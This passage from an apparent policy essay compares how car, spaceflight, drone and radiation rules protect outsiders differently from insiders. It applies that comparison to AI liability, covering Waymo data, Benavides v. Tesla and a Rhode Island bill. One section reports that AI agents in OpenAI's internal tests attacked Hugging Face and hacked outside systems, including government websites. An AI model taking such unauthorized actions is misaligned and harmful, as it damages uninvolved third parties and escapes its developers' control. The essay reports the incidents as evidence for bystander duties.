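White's ratio is based on vehicles from the 1990s, and designs have changed since. In 2003, carmakers agreed to line up the fronts of SUVs better with those of cars. Monfort and Nolan (2019), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that in 1989–1992 SUVs were 132% more likely than cars to kill the driver of a car they hit, but in 2013–2016 they were 28% more likely. Pickups remained far more dangerous. So design can remove much of the danger to people outside the vehicle, and carmakers made some of these changes voluntarily, though under pressure from regulators.

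Programmers of driverless cars might have to choose explicitly, and in advance, between protecting occupants and protecting people outside the car. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one, 76% said it would be more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when respondents considered which car to buy, they preferred one that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a government rule requiring cars to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it.

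The surveys are useful mainly for showing that people can sincerely favour a rule and still avoid products that follow it. They can't be used to predict sales, because the questions were about imaginary purchases and a dilemma that few cars will ever face. Bonnefon and colleagues also pointed out that if driverless cars prevent many crashes, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths, including among pedestrians, than it prevents.

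### Why drivers must insure other people

Governments mostly let drivers choose whether to insure their own cars, but require them to insure against the harm they do to others. Britain has required such liability insurance since 1931. The EU's minimum cover for injuries is €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident, while California's is $30,000 for one injured person.

A person hit by a car didn't choose the driver and couldn't check beforehand whether the driver could pay damages. A court award against a driver without savings is worth little. Such a driver also has less reason to be careful, because she can't lose money she doesn't have. Insurance gives the victim someone to collect from, and premiums that rise after a crash restore some of the driver's incentive to be careful.

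Liability insurance doesn't solve the problem of heavy vehicles endangering other people. In most places, the insurer pays only if its customer was at fault, so a careful driver who owns a heavy pickup pays nothing extra when someone else causes a crash and the pickup's weight makes it fatal. White found that neither liability law nor the usual insurance rules made drivers of large vehicles pay for the added danger.

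Some places arrange insurance differently. In 2019, when the Autopilot crash described below happened in Florida, the state required most drivers to carry $10,000 of cover for their own injuries and $10,000 for damage to other people's property, but none for injuries to others. A 2018 British law makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The person who would otherwise have been driving can usually claim along with everyone else, since that person is then a passenger with little more control over the crash than a pedestrian.

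### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes data comparing its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

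| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The first three rows are good evidence that the cars are much safer for people outside them. But Waymo sorts injuries by type of crash, which doesn't always show who was hurt. For each crash, it counts the worst injury to anyone involved, partly so that the analysis doesn't focus too much on its own passengers. The federal crash reports it relies on don't give the number of people hurt at each level of severity, so Waymo publishes no separate injury rate for its riders or for people in the cars it collides with.

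Its airbag figures are a rough substitute. Human drivers had 1.06 crashes per million miles that set off an airbag in their own vehicle, while Waymo had 0.05, or 95% fewer. For crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, the rates were 1.61 and 0.29. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second leaves crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags went off. Those rates were 0.55 for human drivers and 0.24 for Waymo, a reduction of a little over half. The two counts may not cover exactly the same cities, and an airbag going off is not an injury. Still, the figures suggest that both groups have gained, but people in other vehicles less than Waymo's riders.

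The comparison group is everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or tired. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the streets its taxis use most and for injury crashes not reported to the police. The data exclude freeways and include hardly any driving in snow, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths. Outside analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), which was peer-reviewed, applies the method to the first 56.7 million miles.

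A car that detects hazards earlier protects both its passengers and the pedestrian in front of it, without the trade-off between them in Bonnefon's surveys. The interests of people inside and outside the car conflict most over features like weight, which shift harm from one group to the other.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot, unlike Waymo's system, requires a human driver to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He had pressed the accelerator, raising his speed to 62 mph. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

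Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave McGee no audible warning and did not brake. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him switch it on elsewhere. In three months, Autopilot had also turned off 23 times because he ignored repeated warnings to pay attention. After each of these "strikeouts", he could turn it back on by shifting into park and then drive.

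McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that stopping at signs was his job. A driver's fault had helped Tesla before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. It describes the Benavides case as the first in which the victim was a third party. Tesla again blamed the driver, but Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so McGee's fault could reduce Tesla's share of the damages but not eliminate it, unless the jury found him entirely responsible.

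Judge Bloom let the jury consider whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it wasn't designed for and because it did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside.

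Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) argues that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected a car to restrict where they used Autopilot or to watch them with a camera, and that Tesla had no duty to warn of an obvious danger. Both arguments rely on buyer-centred tests, which fit bystanders badly in older product cases and fit badly here too, since neither victim had bought the car or read its warnings. The Chamber makes a better point about automatic braking, which can protect one person outside the car while endangering another. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake needlessly, and the driver behind may hit it.

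The Chamber also argues that the missing features were not industry custom in 2019. But an expert for the victims testified that General Motors and Ford did not let their systems operate outside the conditions they were built for. Bloom also noted that Tesla has since introduced a one-week suspension for inattentive drivers. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

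### From cars to AI

Testing separately for each group would transfer well to AI. A developer could report how often a payment agent fails the landlord and how often it sends a demand to a stranger, instead of one overall error rate. In a single score, a large improvement for users could hide a smaller one, or even a loss, for everyone else.

The weight studies apply less widely, since they support stricter rules only where a feature helps users by making things worse for other people. A payment agent that threatens court action too readily may be one example, because frightened recipients pay faster, which benefits the landlord. An agent that confuses two names fails both the landlord and the stranger, so the landlord has his own reason to demand a better one. Tesla's weak attention checks were closer to this second case, because stricter checks would have protected McGee as well as the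 couple by the road. But McGee kept turning Autopilot back on, so users don't always demand safety even when it would protect them too.

The biggest difference between cars and AI systems is that regulators and pedestrians can tell who is inside a car. Laura Mack, the tenant who unknowingly negotiated with her landlord's AI agent, could not have said whether she was an insider or an outsider. Even car law doesn't always classify passengers the same way. Crash standards group them with the driver because they sit in the same vehicle, whereas European insurance law groups them with pedestrians because they weren't driving. An AI law would have to decide whether a user counts as an insider because she uses the system or as an outsider because she can't control it.

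Car regulators also know roughly what they are protecting people from. They can use a dummy head to represent almost any pedestrian, because hoods injure people in much the same way. The harms from a wrong payment demand, a faked voice and a biased hiring decision have no common measure, so AI regulators would need several tests even if they agreed on whom to protect.

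## Spaceflight, drones and radiation: risk limits that differ by group

Car regulators protect occupants and pedestrians with separate tests, but they seldom state how much risk either group may bear. American launch rules set that limit as a probability, and radiation rules set it as a dose. Drone rules mostly use weights and distances, but whether a flight is legal often depends on who is underneath.

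### Passengers fly on consent

A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all such licences now come under one set of rules, called Part 450. These rules protect people who are not on board, while the law relies on informed consent for passengers.

Under section 50905 of the US Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a company must tell each passenger in writing about the risks, including the safety record of that type of vehicle. It must also tell them that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The passenger then consents in writing. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006), which implemented this system, aimed to give the general public "an acceptable level of safety", but only to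 make people on board "aware of the risks".

Congress has also partly restricted the FAA's power to write safety rules for passengers and crew, in what is often called a moratorium or "learning period". Until 1 January 2028, the FAA may ban or limit a design feature or operating practice only if that feature or practice has seriously injured or killed someone on board a licensed flight, or contributed to an unplanned event that carried a high risk of doing so. From that date, the FAA may propose rules without waiting for such an event. The restriction was due to end in December 2012, but Congress has postponed the date eight times. It has never applied to rules that protect the public.

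Passengers also have weaker legal claims than people on the ground. Congress added passengers to the waiver of claims with operators, under which each side bears its own losses (Federal Register, 2024). People on the ground sign no waiver, and the operator must carry insurance against their claims.

### Two limits for people on the ground

Section 450.101 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety Requirements*, sets two kinds of risk limit for each launch. *Individual risk* is the chance that the launch will kill or seriously injure one particular person. *Collective risk* is the number of people in a group that a launch would kill or seriously injure, averaged over many launches. Both limits are looser for "neighbouring operations personnel", who work for other companies or agencies at or next to the launch site.

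| Group | Individual limit per launch | Collective limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Neighbouring operations personnel | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Passengers | None | None |

The same figures apply separately to reentry. People in aircraft have their own rule, which limits the chance that dangerous debris hits the plane.

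Suppose 60 people are staying at a campsite near the flight path, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being a casualty. The collective risk is 60 × 0.000001 = 0.00006, so the launch may go ahead if nobody else is at risk. On a holiday weekend with 300 campers, the collective risk is 0.0003, three times the limit, although no camper is in more danger than before. The company must move people, change the flight path or wait. Suppose instead that the only person nearby is a photographer with a risk of five in a million. The collective risk is well below the limit, but the launch breaks the individual limit. The launch would be legal if the photographer were a technician guarding the next launch pad.

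Lawmakers need an individual limit because a collective limit alone would let a company expose one household to a large risk as long as few people lived there. They also need a collective limit, since otherwise the company could fly over any number of people.

Even an average across the whole group can obscure a rare disaster. A failure that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening over a city and would injure 50 people there adds only 0.00005 to the expected casualties. Part 450 therefore also requires operators to consider how many casualties to expect if a foreseeable failure does happen. If that number is above 0.001 in areas the operator doesn't control, the operator must be able to abort the flight or must show that the vehicle is reliable enough.

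That last requirement may change. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that the FAA wants to let operators meet it more easily when a vehicle falls out of orbit on its own, by showing that the vehicle would break into pieces too small and scattered to hurt several people at once. Comments on this and two related proposals close on 9 December, and none of the three would change the limits in the table. In *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, Ryan (2026) expects a broader overhaul of licensing in 2027.

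### Why a technician may face more risk than a guest

Launch sites are crowded. SpaceX's Falcon 9 pad at Kennedy Space Center is within two nautical miles of the pad a competitor used for its Atlas V. Under the older rules, one company's launch could force another to send home from a handful to over a thousand employees for much of a day. The FAA (2019) proposed letting some of those employees stay and face up to ten times the individual risk allowed for the public.

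The exception allows people to stay if they must perform safety, security or other critical tasks at the site and have been notified of the launch. Office staff and janitors have to leave, even if they have permanent badges, because the FAA did not think interrupting their work was disruptive enough to justify the extra risk.

When it adopted the rule, the FAA (2020) also noted that these workers know the hazards and have probably had training, but it does not require that training. The Air Force and NASA, whose standards it partly copied, require training or a trained escort. The FAA considered this too burdensome for launch companies and unnecessary for what it called a "slight increase" in risk. The increase is small in absolute terms, but a regulator that gives training as a reason for a looser limit should make sure that workers get it.

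Blue Origin, SpaceX and other companies wanted the FAA to go further and not count neighbouring workers as members of the public at all. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, proposed extending the looser limit to anyone who had been told about the hazards and chosen to attend. The FAA refused both requests. On the second, it said that being informed was not enough, because guests, unlike neighbouring workers, have no critical task to perform.

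This is hard to reconcile with how the law treats passengers. Unless the FAA grants a waiver, an astronaut's sister may not watch the launch from a spot where her risk exceeds one in a million, even if she understands and accepts the danger. If she buys a seat on the rocket, no limit applies. One possible defence of this difference is that she loses little by watching from further away, whereas nobody can go to space without getting into a rocket. But that defence relies on how much a person would lose by staying out of danger, as well as on consent.

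### Drones: who is underneath

The FAA's Part 107 rules cover drones under 55 pounds. By default, a pilot may not fly one over people, except those directly taking part in the flight, such as a spotter, and those under a roof or in a parked vehicle that offers reasonable protection. Since 2021, pilots have also been able to fly over other people if the drone fits one of four categories:

- Category 1 drones weigh no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.
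- Category 2 drones may be heavier, but must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy.
- Category 3 drones have a limit of 25 foot-pounds and face more restrictions on where they may fly.
- Category 4 drones have an airworthiness certificate, as a crewed aircraft does, and must follow the operating limits attached to it.

The categories depend on how badly a drone could hurt someone, so they resemble capability tiers. In Category 3, though, the pilot's duties also depend on who is below the drone.

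| People below a Category 3 drone | What the pilot may do |
|---|---|
| The flight crew | Hover over them |
| People under a suitable roof or in a parked car | Hover over them |
| People on a closed site who know a drone may fly over them | Hover over them |
| Passers-by on a street | Pass over briefly, but not hover |
| An open-air crowd | Not fly over them at all |

European rules rely more explicitly on the idea of "uninvolved persons", which Regulation (EU) 2019/947 defines as people who are not taking part in the operation, or who don't know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. In the EU's "open" category, which needs no prior authorisation, a drone in the lightest class, under 250 grams, may fly over uninvolved people but not over crowds. A drone in the class below 4 kilograms must normally stay at least 30 metres from them horizontally, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode.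 Heavier drones must fly only where no uninvolved person is likely to be in danger, and at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

Wedding guests can become involved persons, but guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes this difficult. Each guest must agree explicitly, receive clear instructions, broadly understand the risk and be free to refuse without missing the event. A line on a concert ticket or a loudspeaker announcement is not enough. By that standard, few people who click "accept" on an AI company's terms would count as involved. Laura Mack, the tenant who didn't know that an AI agent was answering her emails, wouldn't count either.

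Drone pilots have an advantage over AI operators because they can often see who is below and fly somewhere else. But the rules work only if pilots look. A pilot who plans a flight over an empty field must change course when walkers appear, so the duty applies to everyone present, including people the pilot didn't expect.

### Radiation: one body, three limits

Radiation rules measure exposure in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects how much harm a dose is likely to do. Natural sources give an average American about 3 mSv a year, which doesn't count toward the limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing standards allow a worker 50 mSv a year and a member of the public 1 mSv from a licensed operation. The European Union also uses 1 mSv for the public but normally limits workers to 20 mSv a year.

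Regulators have generally assumed that, at low doses, the risk rises in proportion to the dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, uses a rounded figure of 5% extra risk of fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 mSv). At that rate, a year at the public limit adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, and a year at the American worker limit adds about 1 in 400. Scientists dispute how well the assumption holds at such low doses, so these figures are better for comparing the limits than for predicting deaths.

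The reasons for the gap resemble the FAA's, but radiation regulators turn more of them into legal requirements. Workers are paid for a job that involves exposure. Employers must instruct them about the hazards and monitor the doses of those likely to receive more than a tenth of the limit. Radiation workers are also adults, and there are relatively few of them. The public includes infants and sick people, and its members wear no dose badges and mostly don't know they are being exposed. Because regulators can't measure each person's dose, they need a wider margin for error.

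Radiation dose limits depend on a person's role at the time of exposure. A hospital radiographer has the worker limit on shift, but the public limit applies to any dose she receives at home from a nearby nuclear plant. A secretary at the same hospital has the public limit even at work, because her job doesn't involve radiation. Under American rules, if a worker declares in writing that she is pregnant, her employer must keep the dose to the fetus below 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy, a tenth of her usual annual limit. The fetus has not taken the job, and this limit gives it more protection than a worker but less than a member of the public.

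When the radiographer needs a scan herself, no fixed dose limit applies. A patient receives both the dose and the benefit, and the right dose depends on the illness. Destroying a tumour may require a dose that would be indefensible for a healthy person, so a legal limit could deny a patient life-saving treatment. Doctors must instead justify the procedure and use no more radiation than it needs. For common scans, hospitals can compare their doses with reference levels and investigate unusually high ones.

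Exposure limits still apply to the people around a patient. Someone treated with radioactive iodine, for example, can expose family members at home, so an American hospital may release the patient only if nobody else is likely to receive more than 5 mSv. That is five times the ordinary public limit, presumably because family members have reasons to accept some exposure that strangers do not. However, the rule applies the same 5 mSv limit to strangers who come near the patient.

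In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the proportional-risk assumption and the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", with final rules due within 18 months. The limits at the time were 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, recommended keeping the worker limit but raising the public limit to 5 mSv, which would reduce the ratio between them from 50 to 10.

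Dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle could affect workers more than changing the dose limits. The principle requires employers to keep doses well below the limit where they reasonably can. Without it, an employer could let workers receive doses up to the limit, and the gap between workers' and the public's actual doses would grow even if the ratio between their legal limits shrank.

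### Are the insiders protected enough?

A worker's consent may not be free. Someone with a mortgage in a town with one large employer cannot easily turn down a job at its nuclear plant, and a launch technician who refuses to stay at her post may lose her job. The FAA's definition requires only that she receive notice, not that she agree. Pregnant radiation workers face a similar problem, because the lower limit applies only if they tell their employer. A woman who fears losing her usual duties may not do so, which leaves the fetus without the extra protection.

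Defenders of the higher worker limits can reply that these limits don't depend on consent alone. No radiation worker can waive the 50 mSv ceiling, even if she needs the money. Applying the public limit to everyone would also make some medical and nuclear work impossible, or spread it over many more workers, each of whom would receive some radiation getting to and from the job. The total dose could rise even as the highest individual doses fell. This is a good argument for some gap between the groups, but it doesn't justify a factor of 50, since medical and nuclear work continues in the EU, where the factor is 20.

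The case for protecting space passengers better is stronger, since their consent replaces the risk limit. It is also doubtful how informed that consent can be. Companies must disclose the vehicle's safety record, but a short record is weak evidence of the true risk. If a vehicle has flown 30 times without killing anyone, its true rate of fatal accidents could still be almost one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. An expert with the same information could not estimate the risk much better, so the problem would remain even if every passenger read the form.

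As of May 2025, no passenger had died on a commercial spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, although a crew member died in a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014. Supporters of the learning period argue that detailed rules written now would lock in designs before engineers know which are safest. In April 2025, the FAA's advisory committee on the safety of people on board concluded that existing arrangements suited an industry that "remains in an early development phase" (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*). The FAA had convened the committee to collect recommendations from industry, which has an obvious interest in the answer. However, the agency had told Congress in September 2023 that both it and the companies were ready to develop a new safety framework (Congressional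 Research Service, 2025).

The argument about immature technology is reasonable for a few years, but it gets weaker with each extension. It also depends on what regulators know rather than on what passengers have agreed to. If passengers' consent were enough, Congress would have no reason to set an end date.

Protecting the public can also put passengers in danger. The traditional way to stop an errant rocket is to blow it up before it reaches a populated area, which could kill anyone on board. SpARC, a committee that advised the FAA on reforming Part 450, called such explosive systems "antithetical to human space flight vehicles". As with heavy cars, a feature that helps one group can hurt the other, and with separate limits, the regulator at least has to notice the conflict.

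### Small risks that add up

Some companies think the public has too much protection. SpARC argued that the launch limits date from standards the federal launch sites adopted over 15 years ago, and that they may now hold back launches that the economy and the military need. The FAA had already loosened the collective limit once, when *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced three limits of 0.00003, for debris, toxic gas and blast, with the combined limit of 0.0001. Because the new limit has only one significant digit, a calculated risk of 0.000149 rounds down to 0.0001 and the launch passes.

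The FAA refused to loosen the individual limit at the same time. One company had suggested basing it on the highest risk that earlier launches had imposed without hurting anyone. The FAA replied that a clean record was to be expected from a few thousand launches with a one-in-a-million risk each. For the same reason, the record can't prove that the limit is strict enough either.

A better criticism is that the limits apply to each launch separately. Someone who lives beside a launch site and bears the maximum allowed risk from 50 launches a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000. That happens to equal the estimated cancer risk from a year at the public radiation limit, though a rocket could injure someone immediately and the cancer might take decades to develop. Radiation limits cover a whole year, so a nuclear plant can't expose its neighbours to another 1 mSv for each new job. The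 FAA asked SpARC to consider an annual risk budget for the whole launch industry, but the members could not agree on one.

AI systems would make this problem much larger because they act far more often than rockets launch. If payment agents sent 500 million messages a year and only one in a million was a wrongful demand, 500 people would receive one each year. A limit on the error rate that looked strict would still allow the number of victims to grow as the number of customers grew.

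## The case for stricter duties toward bystanders

Regulators of rocket launches and radiation already protect outsiders more than insiders. People who want AI law to do the same argue that markets give companies some reason to protect customers but little reason to protect strangers, and that strangers never agreed to the risk. Since 2025, American lawmakers have written parts of this view into bills, most of them after AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026.

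### Customers and strangers

The economist Steven Shavell (1980) set out the economic argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. He analysed businesses that injure customers separately from businesses that injure strangers, because only customers consider the danger when deciding what to buy.

Suppose a product costs $100 and does $12 of harm on average, for example because one in a thousand causes a $12,000 injury. For another $5, the maker could add a precaution that cuts the average harm to $4. The precaution is worth having because it prevents $8 of harm. Suppose also that nobody can sue and that competition keeps prices close to costs.

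| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $105 |
| Expected harm | $12 | $4 |
| Cost to a buyer who bears the harm | $112 | $109 |
| Cost to a buyer whose product harms strangers | $100 | $105 |

A product might sell for $100 and cause $12 in expected harm, while a safer version sells for $105 and causes $4. An informed buyer who bears the harm compares totals of $112 and $109 and prefers the safer version, so the maker has a reason to offer it even without a law. If strangers bear the harm, the buyer compares only the prices and chooses the more dangerous product. A maker who adds the precaution anyway will lose sales to one who doesn't. Buyers who bear the harm but don't know about it will also choose the cheaper product.

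Now suppose the strangers can sue for negligence. A court would call it careless to omit a $5 precaution that prevents $8 of harm, so the maker adds it and charges $105. The remaining $4 of harm still falls on strangers, because a careful maker owes them nothing. Someone who values the product at $107 will buy it, although it costs society $109. Under strict liability, the maker must also pay the $4 and raises the price to $109, so this person doesn't buy. Shavell argues that, in general, negligence liability makes a business careful, while strict liability also limits how much of a risky activity it carries on. When the victims are informed customers, they consider the $4 when deciding whether to buy, so liability is less necessary.

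Each extra message or transaction by an AI agent costs its operator almost nothing. Even a careful letting agency therefore has little reason to limit how many payment demands its AI agent sends if the errors its precautions miss harm other people.

Strict liability can also make victims careless. A company that expects full compensation for every intrusion has less reason to secure its own servers. Shavell therefore also analysed strict liability with a defence that applies when the victim failed to take reasonable care. That defence wouldn't affect the woman who received the wrong payment demand, because she couldn't have prevented it.

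So far the argument only concerns who should pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives reasons to impose duties in advance as well, including that a business may be unable to pay for the harm it causes and that its victims may never sue. Failure to sue is especially common among bystanders, who may not know which system harmed them. If only one victim in ten claims compensation, the maker in the example expects to pay $1.20 without the precaution and $0.40 with it. The precaution would save the maker 80 cents in compensation but cost $5, so even strict liability would not give it a financial reason to take the precaution. A safety rule could require it.

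### Risks that people choose

Bystanders have not agreed to the risk, gain little from it and often can't avoid it. A person who dislikes what an AI assistant does with her calendar can delete the assistant, but deleting an app doesn't help a woman whose photograph someone else has turned into pornography.

The economic and moral arguments lead to different conclusions about how strict the duties should be. In Shavell's example, the same $5 precaution is right for customers and strangers, and the only difference is that strangers need more legal protection to get it. Under the moral argument, if imposing a risk on people without their agreement is worse than letting them choose it, a developer might have to spend $10 to prevent $8 of harm to strangers. Someone can accept the economic argument and still think everybody deserves the same level of safety.

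In a version of the moral argument, the legal scholar George Fletcher held in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that victims should recover without proving fault when someone exposes them to a risk much greater than, and different in kind from, any they impose in return. Drivers endanger one another in similar ways, so it is reasonable to make them prove negligence. A pilot who crashes into a house has endangered people who did nothing comparable to him. This principle applies better to some AI risks than to others. A tenant may have his own AI agent that pesters the landlord's staff, and such risks will become more mutual as more people use agents. But hardly anyone outside the AI companies tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on a scale that could endanger those companies.

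In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much it matters whether people agree to a risk. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars for several activities. He counted hunting, skiing and smoking as voluntary, and electric power as involuntary. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk when they choose it as when they don't.

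Starr assumed that the risks people live with are risks they accept. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) challenged this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* A high death rate may only show that people didn't know the danger or had no better option. The researchers asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption. They would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, but their standards also depended on whether a risk was familiar, controllable or dreaded.

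Voluntary risks are often familiar and controllable too. Skiing is voluntary, but it is also familiar, and skiers can slow down, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference Starr found comes from choice. Fischhoff's sample was small and hardly representative, but the objection to Starr's method doesn't depend on it. It is reasonable to conclude that people want more protection from risks they haven't chosen, though not a thousand times more. The ratios regulators have adopted are much smaller, at 10 for workers near an American launch site and 20 to 50 for radiation workers.

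### AI agents attack outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that during internal testing, several of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). About 1,000 agents took part, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. By early September, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described other tests over the previous two months in which agents had taken unauthorized actions. AI companies have since disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

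Hugging Face was purely a bystander. It had not agreed to take part, and it could not leave a test it didn't know about. OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, so no paying customer might have demanded a safer product. OpenAI had reasons to prevent the attack, such as its reputation and the risk of a lawsuit, but they were not enough.

A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered these incidents. An exposure rule could apply as soon as agents might reach other people's systems, and require the developer to show beforehand that it can contain the agents. A capability rule could impose the same duty on anyone testing a powerful enough model. The attacks are therefore strong evidence that developers owe outsiders some duty during tests, but weaker evidence that exposure is the best trigger for it.

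### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are stronger evidence for an exposure rule because even weak models can make them. In 2023, schoolboys in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls into fake nude images. The youngest girl was 11. A youth court later sentenced 15 children to a year's probation.

Training Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model from 2022, took about $600,000 of computing power at market prices. Stability AI released it for anyone to download and modify, and people have since built "nudify" tools on models of this kind. A capability tier that starts at $100 million in training costs would not cover such a model, even if people used it to humiliate many girls.

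The app also did exactly what its users wanted, so they had no reason to demand a safer version and would probably have switched to another app if the company had made one. This is an extreme case of the last row of Shavell's table, because the precaution makes the product worse for the people who choose it. Warning users could not have helped, because they used the app to cause the harm.

American law mostly deals with nonconsensual intimate images after they exist. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A stricter duty toward bystanders would also bind companies that offer AI image tools, for example by requiring them to block requests to undress real people. An application tier could achieve much the same by banning "nudify" apps, but it would work less well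 for a general image model whose maker never advertised this use.

### Rhode Island's bill

In January 2025, Representatives Carson, Spears and Cotter introduced House bill H5224 in the Rhode Island General Assembly. The bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to "non-users". It addressed who pays after an injury and did not require tests before release.

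The bill would have applied only to very large models, those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that *fine-tuned* such a model (trained it further on additional data) would have become a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. After smaller changes, the original developer would have stayed responsible for the modified copy, but this rule stopped at $1 million in spending. A copy that someone fine-tuned for $5 million therefore seems to fall into neither class, unless they also combined it with other software.

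A developer of a covered model would have had to compensate an injured non-user "regardless of the degree of care" it had taken, if the case met two conditions:

- The model caused the injury by doing something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult had done it.
- The user did not intend this conduct and could not reasonably have anticipated it, and neither could any business that had modified the model or built tools around it.

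The first condition makes the bill less radical than its language suggests, because a developer would not have had to pay for every injury its model caused. Its liability would have resembled that of an employer, who must usually pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer hired and supervised that employee well. The second condition limits the developer's liability to unexpected harm. If a user deliberately set a model to defraud someone, the victim would have had to rely on other laws.

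Many crimes and intentional wrongs require a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. Under the bill, a court would presume that the model had the necessary intent if a human who acted the same way would have had it. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but could not argue that AI systems have no mental states.

Developers would also have had two defences. They could have shown that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that the harm came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. If a hospital's model missed a tumour that a competent radiologist could also have missed, the developer would not have been strictly liable, even though the patient was not a user. Both defences largely amount to showing that the first condition was not met, but the developer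 would have had to prove it. The bill also excluded defamation, so someone whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime could not have sued under it.

The woman who received the wrong payment demand would have had an uncertain claim. A careful clerk would have checked the address, so the AI agent's behaviour might well count as negligent. But if the developer had warned the letting agency that the agent sometimes confuses names, the agency could have anticipated the error. She could then no longer sue the developer under the bill and would have to prove that the agency was careless. She would also need to have suffered a kind of harm that ordinary negligence law covers, and courts often refuse to compensate people who have only lost money or been frightened.

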